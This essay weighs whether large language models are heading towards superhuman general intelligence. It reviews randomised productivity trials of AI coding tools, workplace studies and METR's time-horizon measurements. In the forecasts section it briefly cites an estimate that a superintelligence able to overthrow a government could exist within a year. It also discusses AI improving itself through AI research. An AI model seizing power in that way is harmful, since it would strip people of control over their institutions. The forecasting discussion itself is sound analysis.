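# Are large language models on a path to superhuman general intelligence? Weighing capability trends against measured productivity gains

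## The question and the reasoning under test

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 they have become more useful at work, most clearly in programming. Some people infer that the same progress leads to machines far smarter than any human. Others answer that it only makes LLMs better tools. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, because the inference has several steps and a person can accept the early ones while rejecting the rest.

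### What the words mean

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Its developers train it in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that did come next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each guess is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right word. In base 2, a model that gave the right word one chance in eight gets a penalty of 3, and one that gave it one chance in two gets a penalty of 1. Nobody specifies what the network should learn. It picks up some grammar, some facts about chemistry and the habit of closing brackets in computer code because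 each of these lowers the penalty.

Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text. To make it good at jobs, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at set tasks, the attempts are scored, and the behaviour that scored well is strengthened. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) gives an example from finance in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*. A data company hires an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts (purchases of foreign firms, largely with borrowed money). The expert builds a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy thousands of such environments for their models to practise in.

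In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares pretraining to building a car and the later training to tuning it. The comparison somewhat understates the value of reinforcement learning, which has since improved models a great deal, but the two kinds of training do differ. Pretraining can cover any subject that people write about because the text itself provides the right answers. Reinforcement learning requires someone to define success first, so its gains might stay close to the tasks that someone chose to score.

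An agent is a model that works in a loop. For example, it might write code, run it, read the error message, and change the code, repeating these steps until the task is done. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes typing a request into a phone during a walk. OpenAI's coding agent Codex built a working website before the walk ended.

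"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a person or machine can do, and "superhuman" describes how well they do them. A spam filter is narrow. An office worker is general, since the same person can learn new accounting software and then calm down an angry client. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned from millions of games against itself and beat earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Like chess engines and pocket calculators, it is superhuman but narrow.

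The word "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI) dates from the early 2000s and, according to *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, was meant simply to distinguish it from the narrow systems of the day. LLMs blur this distinction. One model can translate, debug programs and prove theorems, a far wider range of tasks than AlphaGo Zero could do. Yet the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still classes OpenAI's GPT-6 as narrow: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." This unevenness is usually called jaggedness.

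Below, AGI means an AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some writers also require it to learn from as few examples as a person needs. Superhuman general intelligence, or superintelligence, means an AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work.

### Two readings of one record

On what might be called the better-tool reading, AI has gone from a modestly useful tool to a somewhat more useful one, and this is little evidence about whether it will far surpass human intelligence. Yarrow Bouchard's October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, makes a strong version of this case. Bouchard wrote that LLMs were "mostly turning out to be a disappointment in terms of their economic usefulness", and argued that if they did the same intellectual tasks as people, they would be replacing labour or raising productivity.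 Bouchard found little sign of either, citing two productivity trials with mixed or negative results, and concluded that LLMs' high test scores come mostly from memorised material plus a modest ability to fill in between known examples. Bouchard therefore put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%.

Newport had reached a milder version of this conclusion that August, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote that the newer training methods "can lead to incrementally better products, but not the continued large leaps" that the companies' chief executives were promising. Many people who use the tools still feel this way. In November 2026 a reader named Jim, who uses AI daily at work, told Patel that rapid progress towards superintelligence "is not what I am seeing at all".

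Part of Bouchard's case no longer holds. Bouchard wrote that LLMs had failed to come up with a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight despite all the text they had generated. Less than a year after the post, OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is hard to see how memory and light interpolation could produce such results. These proofs don't affect the economic half of the argument, because a proof about fluid flow doesn't improve customer support.

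On the late-sign reading, general ability is growing fast, and usefulness is a delayed and partial sign of it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel (2026) expects systems "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030. He had changed his mind within about three months, largely because of mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils, and the prize problem followed a year later.

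Patel concedes a striking amount to Jim. He says that today's models are worse than humans at almost everything, and that their weakness at learning on the job limits their value. He bases his forecast on what he thinks will happen once AI can do AI research, and hardly at all on how helpful the products are now.

In a less careful version of the late-sign reading, the ability is already there and people are slow to use it. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that a typical power user draws on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed old habits for the slow transition. It also cites a survey in which almost 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years before. These figures show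 that use is uneven and still spreading, but not that heavier use would help everyone else. A company with a weak product could blame its customers' habits just as easily. Uptake is not evidence of ability if slow and fast uptake both count as signs of it.

An example with invented numbers helps show why usefulness is an awkward gauge of a model's ability. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and checking a model's attempt takes 15. If the attempt is good, the person is finished; if it is bad, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of *p*, the expected time is 15 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes. At *p* = 0.25 that is 60 minutes, so a model that has improved from always failing to succeeding a quarter of the time still saves no time. At *p* = 0.5 the speed-up (time without AI divided by time with it) is 1.33. At *p* = 1 it is 4, and a more intelligent model cannot raise it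 further while checking still takes 15 minutes.

The same calculation also counts against the late-sign reading. If checking time fell to 5 minutes, perhaps through better automatic tests, the speed-up at *p* = 0.5 would rise from 1.33 to 1.71 with no change in the model. Ability and usefulness can therefore each grow without the other, so inferring one from the other requires further evidence.

### The inference, step by step

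Written out, the reasoning from better tools to superintelligence looks like this:

1. The tools help people more than they did.
2. They help more because the models are more capable.
3. That capability is general.
4. Its growth will continue.
5. Continued growth passes human level by a wide margin.

Step 1 is only evidence for step 2. Someone who measures capability directly can skip step 1, as Patel more or less does, so a disappointing productivity trial weakens the argument less than it seems to. Steps 3 to 5 have no such alternative support. If capability turns out to be growing only on tasks that can be scored automatically, the argument fails at step 3, however high the scores are.

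Sceptics used to dispute the early steps of the argument. Bouchard, for example, disputes the size of the gains at work (step 1) and doubts that test scores measure intelligence (steps 2 and 3). The sceptics who wrote in 2026 mostly don't dispute the early steps. The shift is clear in their essays, but there are too few of them to serve as a survey of opinion.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) observes that AI companies once aimed at general intelligence but now pursue coding and AI research in particular. He disputes the natural inference that superintelligence in every domain will arrive soon after machines take over AI research. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

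Gautam Mukunda (2026) disputes step 4 in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He sets out the extrapolation fairly, from grade-school arithmetic to a Millennium Prize problem in three years, but objects that learning gets harder the more one knows. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) quantifies a related doubt in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He accepts that narrow superintelligence exists today and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

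It is easy to read too much into Naam's conclusion, because the five steps don't depend on an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. An explosion would bring superintelligence sooner, but the steps require only that growth continue for long enough. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his site, is agnostic about an explosion and still thinks AI will probably soon be far above human level on most or all dimensions. To reject the conclusion of the five steps outright, a sceptic has to argue that growth stops, stays narrow or levels off near human level.

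That last possibility is why step 5 is separate from step 4. A quantity can keep growing and still stay below a ceiling, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … grows with every term but never reaches 1. Nobody has given a good reason why the ceiling on intelligence would be at the human level, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed that level in Go. But Go has a clear winner, and it is less obvious how a system would surpass human experts in work that only they can judge.

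In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. He also lists the rapid transformation of society as a separate claim. The five steps do not include it, since a superintelligence might exist for some time before it changed much.

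### Which AI is supposed to get there?

The claim that LLMs are on a path to superintelligence can mean at least three things. The first is that LLMs alone will reach it, given larger networks, more text and more reinforcement learning. The second is that it will be reached by systems that combine an LLM with tools, memory, programs that check its work and perhaps many copies of itself. The third is that AI of some kind will reach it, with LLMs as a stage on the way or even a detour.

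Most confident scepticism is about LLMs alone. Bouchard reports that around three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI, but this finding doesn't address the two wider claims. Newport (2026) returned to the subject in September, after AI had begun to succeed in mathematics, with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He maintains that "Simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough", and adds that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as self-driving cars and the programs that won a Nobel prize for work on proteins, have very little to do with LLMs. He means this as reassurance that slowing the LLM companies would not stall AI in general, but it also implies that AI could keep advancing even if LLMs reached a dead end.

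The distinction between an LLM and a system built on one has also been shifting. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, recalls a once-common objection that LLMs think in a single pass and cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. Models now write out long chains of reasoning, review them and extend them. This either refutes the objection or concedes it by adding something the original LLMs lacked, depending mostly on what one calls an LLM. The supplement leaves open whether LLMs will reach superintelligence, and warns that another approach may succeed soon if they don't.

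Sceptics about LLMs tend to miss how Patel's route connects the three claims. If LLM-based agents become good enough at AI research, they might find the successor to the LLM. LLMs would then have been on the path to superhuman general intelligence without reaching it themselves. Newport calls this sort of story "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people skip the technical details. He is right that the story needs details, and Patel's essay tries to supply some.

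Nearly all the published forecasts are about the widest claim. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance that on the current trajectory a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil puts the odds of an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts them at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone could accept any of these forecasts and still agree with Newport that scaling up LLMs will not be enough.

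## How much AI tools speed up people's work

Users' own reports are unreliable evidence for step 1 of the inference, that AI tools help people more than they used to. To work out how much time a tool saved, users have to compare how long the job took with how long it would have taken without the tool, which they can only guess. When researchers compared such guesses with recorded times in 2025, the guesses were wrong even about whether AI had saved time.

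### What a randomised trial measures

Recorded times can mislead too. If the keenest users of AI were already the fastest workers, comparing users with non-users overstates the tool's effect. Comparing the same person's tasks with and without AI can also overstate it, if people use AI for the tasks that suit it. A randomised trial addresses both problems. Participants list their upcoming tasks, a computerised coin flip decides whether they may use AI for each one, and they record how long each takes. Over enough tasks, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time can be attributed to the tool.

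Participants have to define the tasks before a coin flip decides which ones allow AI. Otherwise someone with AI might split one job into three and seem to have done three times as much. On the chosen tasks, participants are allowed but not required to use AI, so the trial measures the effect of having the tool available, including any time lost using it when it doesn't help.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

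METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. They brought 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

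Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. That is a speed-up of 0.84 (1/1.19), where anything below 1 is a slowdown. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 2% longer to 39% longer. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but weak evidence of how much. The raw averages showed a larger gap of 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were, by chance, slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' advance estimates of how long each task would take.

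Those estimates also show that the developers misjudged the tools. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their error was specific to AI, since they judged fairly well which tasks would be long and which short (the correlation between forecast and actual time was around 0.6 both with AI and without). Outsiders were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

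Screen recordings partly explain why the developers felt faster with AI while working more slowly. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idling. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which people can easily mistake for taking less time.

As for the slowdown itself, Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found support for five:

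- The developers were over-optimistic, which presumably led them to use AI on tasks where it cost time.
- They knew their projects very well, so there was less for a tool to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- The models lacked the unwritten knowledge that a long-time contributor has about how a project does things.

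Lack of practice with the tools seems to explain less of the slowdown than critics might expect. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it. But the trial was too small to settle which causes mattered most, and Becker and colleagues caution against relying on any one of them.

Experts working on code they know well are among the hardest people for a tool to help. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against generalising, and say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates how much the results could vary. If the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of the study could plausibly find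 that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. The re-analysis still estimates a 66% to 79% chance of an average slowdown with the tools of early 2025.

When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the forecast length of a task. Given the 19% slowdown, that is very roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19 ≈ 1.24). Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a gain even though the tools were slowing developers down. The same problem could affect any study that counts output instead of time.

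### The follow-up, and the people who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. For the returning developers, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% (a speed-up of 1.22 times), with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4% (1.04 times), with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

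Better tools probably explain part of the large apparent swing from the 19% slowdown to the returning developers' result. But METR called the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the effect had grown, because the tasks assigned by coin flip were no longer a fair sample of the developers' work. Suppose a developer has four tasks. Three take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the fourth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Together they take 26 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, a speed-up of 3.25. If the developer leaves the fourth task off the list to avoid the risk of spending 20 hours on it, the trial includes only the three tasks on which AI makes no difference, and the measured speed-up is 1, meaning no gain.

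This problem arose in the trial, where between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding the kind of task in the example, which would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Selection began before developers chose their tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and these were presumably the people who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. After tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, some developers were less likely to finish the ones without it, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the measured average time for work without AI was too short.

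Agents also made tasks harder to time, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. Several found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. If they counted all the waiting time, AI looked slower than it was.

Nearly all of this pushes the estimate down, so METR treats it as a probable lower bound. One objection is that the developers who refused to work without AI may be wrong in believing that it saved them a lot of time, as the developers in the first trial were.

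The data from the second trial allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) separated out the tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time on those tasks by 12%, against 5% on the rest, so the predictions were somewhat informative, though the real savings were modest. TFD then made the deliberately generous assumption that the missing half of the work resembled the most favourable part of what METR observed. That raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25. The true figure could be higher still if the missing tasks were unlike anything in the sample, as the 20-hour task would be.

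A developer might never have done the 20-hour task by hand. If so, AI made the task worth doing, and the benefit is the value of the finished work minus two hours of effort, rather than 18 hours saved. METR therefore asked people separately about speed and value in a May 2026 survey. Speed meant the difference in how long tasks take, and value meant what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The two are likely to diverge as agents take on more work that people would otherwise have skipped.

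### One model against another

If good programmers will no longer work without AI, a study can give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or Fable 5 from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

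The fixed task removes the most damaging bias of the previous trial, since nobody can hold back the jobs they would hate to do by hand. A gain of 1.8 times between two models released four months apart is also far larger than anything in the earlier METR trials. But the 1.8 compares one model with another, so it does not directly measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. That figure would be 1.8 multiplied by the speed-up from Opus 4.6 on the task, which the pilot did not set out to measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, the total would be 2.7. If it slowed them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed the first group, the total would be about 1.5.

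The result also depends on the kind of task. Speeding up a script tends to bring quick gains at first and then slower ones. After that slowdown, even a small improvement can take hours of extra work, so a small difference in quality translates into a large difference in time. The task also suits current models because its score is a running time that a computer can measure immediately. METR presents the work as a pilot of a method, so its single estimate should count only as preliminary evidence.

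A much larger comparison found nearly the opposite. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. It measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that were merged, or accepted into the project, within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers didn't slow down during the suspension either. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release.

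This measure has limited ability to show improvement because more than nine in ten of these pull requests were merged anyway, usually by the developers who wrote them. Hua also checked outcomes that had more room to change. Across six other model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This result is consistent with no gain and hard to reconcile with a large one.

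Both findings can be true. A count of merged changes would miss a developer who does the same work in less time. The two studies also compared Fable 5 with different models, Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6. Hua suspects the main reason is that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do, so a better model adds little. The developers' choices are consistent with this, since 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5 in the three days before the ban but only 27% did in the two weeks after access returned. METR's pilot used a task on which it is always possible to do better, so a stronger model could still improve the result.

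### Results from workplaces

Company studies are less controlled than trials but cover many more people. Programmers at Microsoft had used GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into their code editors, for several years when the company rolled out two command-line coding agents in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) analysed the records of tens of thousands of engineers and estimated that those who took up the agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted through the four months of data.

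That 24% is more impressive than it looks because it comes on top of whatever the older assistant was already contributing. But the engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the agents, and busier engineers were more likely to try them, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model predicts what adopters would have done without the agents. Pull requests can also increase without more work getting done, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

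Earlier research on programmers is also encouraging but hard to translate into hours. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, with larger gains among the less experienced. It also cites a laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues that found a gain of 56%. The task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript, which Becker and colleagues consider unlike most programming and probably similar to much of the models' training text.

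One of the strongest field studies outside programming is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced a chat assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of customer problems solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled workers gained much more, and the most experienced hardly gained at all. The programming studies show the same pattern, which makes METR's result for veteran developers less of an outlier. The assistant predates today's models by several years.

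In a 2025 experiment, Ali Merali gave people different models to use for consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. Hua reports that each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. Three years at that rate would make people 1.28 times as fast as they were with the first model (1 / 0.92³), well below the 1.8 in METR's pilot. But the tasks were written for the study, so the experiment didn't directly measure speedups in real offices.

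Most other evidence from outside programming is about how people use AI and what they think of it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much AI would speed them up, the survey result is better evidence of enthusiasm than of speed.

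The same caution applies to AI companies' reports about their own staff. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its power users estimated a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x. Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, according to a comment relayed by the LessWrong user wunan. The developers in METR's first trial thought they were working at 1.25x their normal speed, but the measured figure was 0.84x, a slowdown, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's median from 2x to about 1.3x, although the error may differ for other people using better tools.

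Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, argues that this implies its researchers work more than twice as fast, if each line of code is worth as much as before and the code is no wordier. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about wordiness is doubtful, since AI code in METR's first trial was about 1.5 times as long for the same work, but an increase of that size explains only a small part of an eightfold rise. METR later studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors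 had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

### Two very large rewrites

Some of the most striking claims about speed in 2026 come from single projects with no comparison group. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes a rewrite of Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes a similar job at GitHub, which rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

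That estimate is the same kind of guess that the developers in METR's first trial got wrong by a factor of 1.5. But an error would have to be more than ten times as large to erase the gain in Bun's case. Bun's 535,000 lines in 11 days come to almost 49,000 lines a day. A programmer translating 1,000 lines every working day, a generous rate, would need more than two years.

The rewrites don't show how often such gains occur, because people write up the projects that succeed and choose projects that suit the tool. Rewriting a program suits AI unusually well because the old program already specifies what the new one has to do, and a computer can run both and compare the results. Most work has no existing correct result to check against. Quite possibly, neither project would have gone ahead without AI, in which case the benefit was a new version of a program that already worked, not two years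 of saved work.

### Is "somewhat more useful" still right?

The better-tool reading holds that AI went from modestly useful to somewhat more useful. "Modestly useful" if anything overstates how much the tools helped in early 2025, at least for experts working in code they knew well. "Somewhat more useful" matches the middle of the evidence since then. METR's second trial measured speed-ups of 1.04 and 1.22 and probably missed some of the benefit, and Microsoft's engineers produced about a quarter more. That description was fair for an ordinary programmer doing ordinary tasks in early 2026, and Hua's results suggest that it still roughly holds for routine code changes, despite the stronger models released since then. Office work outside programming may well have gained less, though the studies there are fewer and mostly older.

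"Somewhat more useful" understates what AI tools do for large programming jobs with a clear specification. By mid-2026, one person with an agent could finish in days or months what had recently taken a team a year or more. This is so far above the average speed-up that a single figure for AI no longer means much without the task it refers to. How much a faster task adds to a company's total output is a further question.

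Step 1 therefore holds, and the evidence is strongest for programming. But the averages are a poor guide to step 2 because they depend heavily on which tasks people give the AI tools.

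## How capability is measured and how fast it has grown

To test step 2, that the tools help more because the models are more capable, we need a measure that doesn't depend on which jobs people give the AI. Benchmarks provide one, since every model attempts the same tasks and is scored the same way. But a score of 62% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks, and scores can't pass 100% however much the models improve. In March 2025, METR proposed expressing ability as a length of time instead. Its graph of the results is now probably the best-known chart in AI.

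### From task times to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and it times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples (for 1 hour and 4 hours it gives 2 hours). A model working as an agent then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

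Models tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer. In a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) describes the decline with a logistic curve, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

METR chooses *h* and β for each model to make the observed passes and fails as probable as possible. The formula gives ½ when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so the curve is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

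Here are two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The two models have the same 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is 30 minutes for one and only 7.5 minutes for the other. (In general, the 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/β).) Someone who needs reliable results would much prefer the first model.

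A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, when they finish it at all. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

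### The record so far

The March 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at seven months, but it was 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards.

The new tasks account for part of this speed. On the old tasks, the same two periods gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days. Changing the tasks lowered the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

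METR published its next estimate within weeks, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, discusses the result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The other figures below come from the January revision.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
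| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, leaving few hard ones with which to measure its limit. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

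METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of tasks, some of them far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results from The Information. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these.

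A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the two recent figures in the January revision. Growth has therefore continued at the faster pace, with no clear sign of further acceleration. A forum post on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, described the new pace as tenfold growth a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown was visible by November.

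Cotra's forecast is a fairer test of extrapolation than any curve drawn afterwards. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Suspecting that progress had sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about two, and her forecast was also too low even though she had allowed for faster progress. This is only one forecast, and METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the measurement, but the error is evidence against the sceptics' view.

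### What a 2,000-hour horizon would mean

The horizon grows about tenfold a year at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and 3.3-fold at the old pace of one every seven months. Growing from 40 hours to 2,000, roughly a full-time working year, requires 5.6 doublings. That would take until mid-2028 at the recent pace (about 20 months) or early 2030 at the old one (about 40 months). At the recent pace, the horizon would reach one working month in mid-2027, whereas METR's original trend put that in 2030.

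By METR's definition, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing a well-specified software or research task that takes a skilled newcomer a working year. Such a model would be extremely capable, but it could still be far from AGI.

METR likens its human times to those of a newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. A company's own staff, who already know the project, might finish a year-long task on METR's scale in a fraction of that time. The task must also be a single piece of work whose parts depend on one another, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes the next fault. METR treats a set of 2,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 2,000 times.

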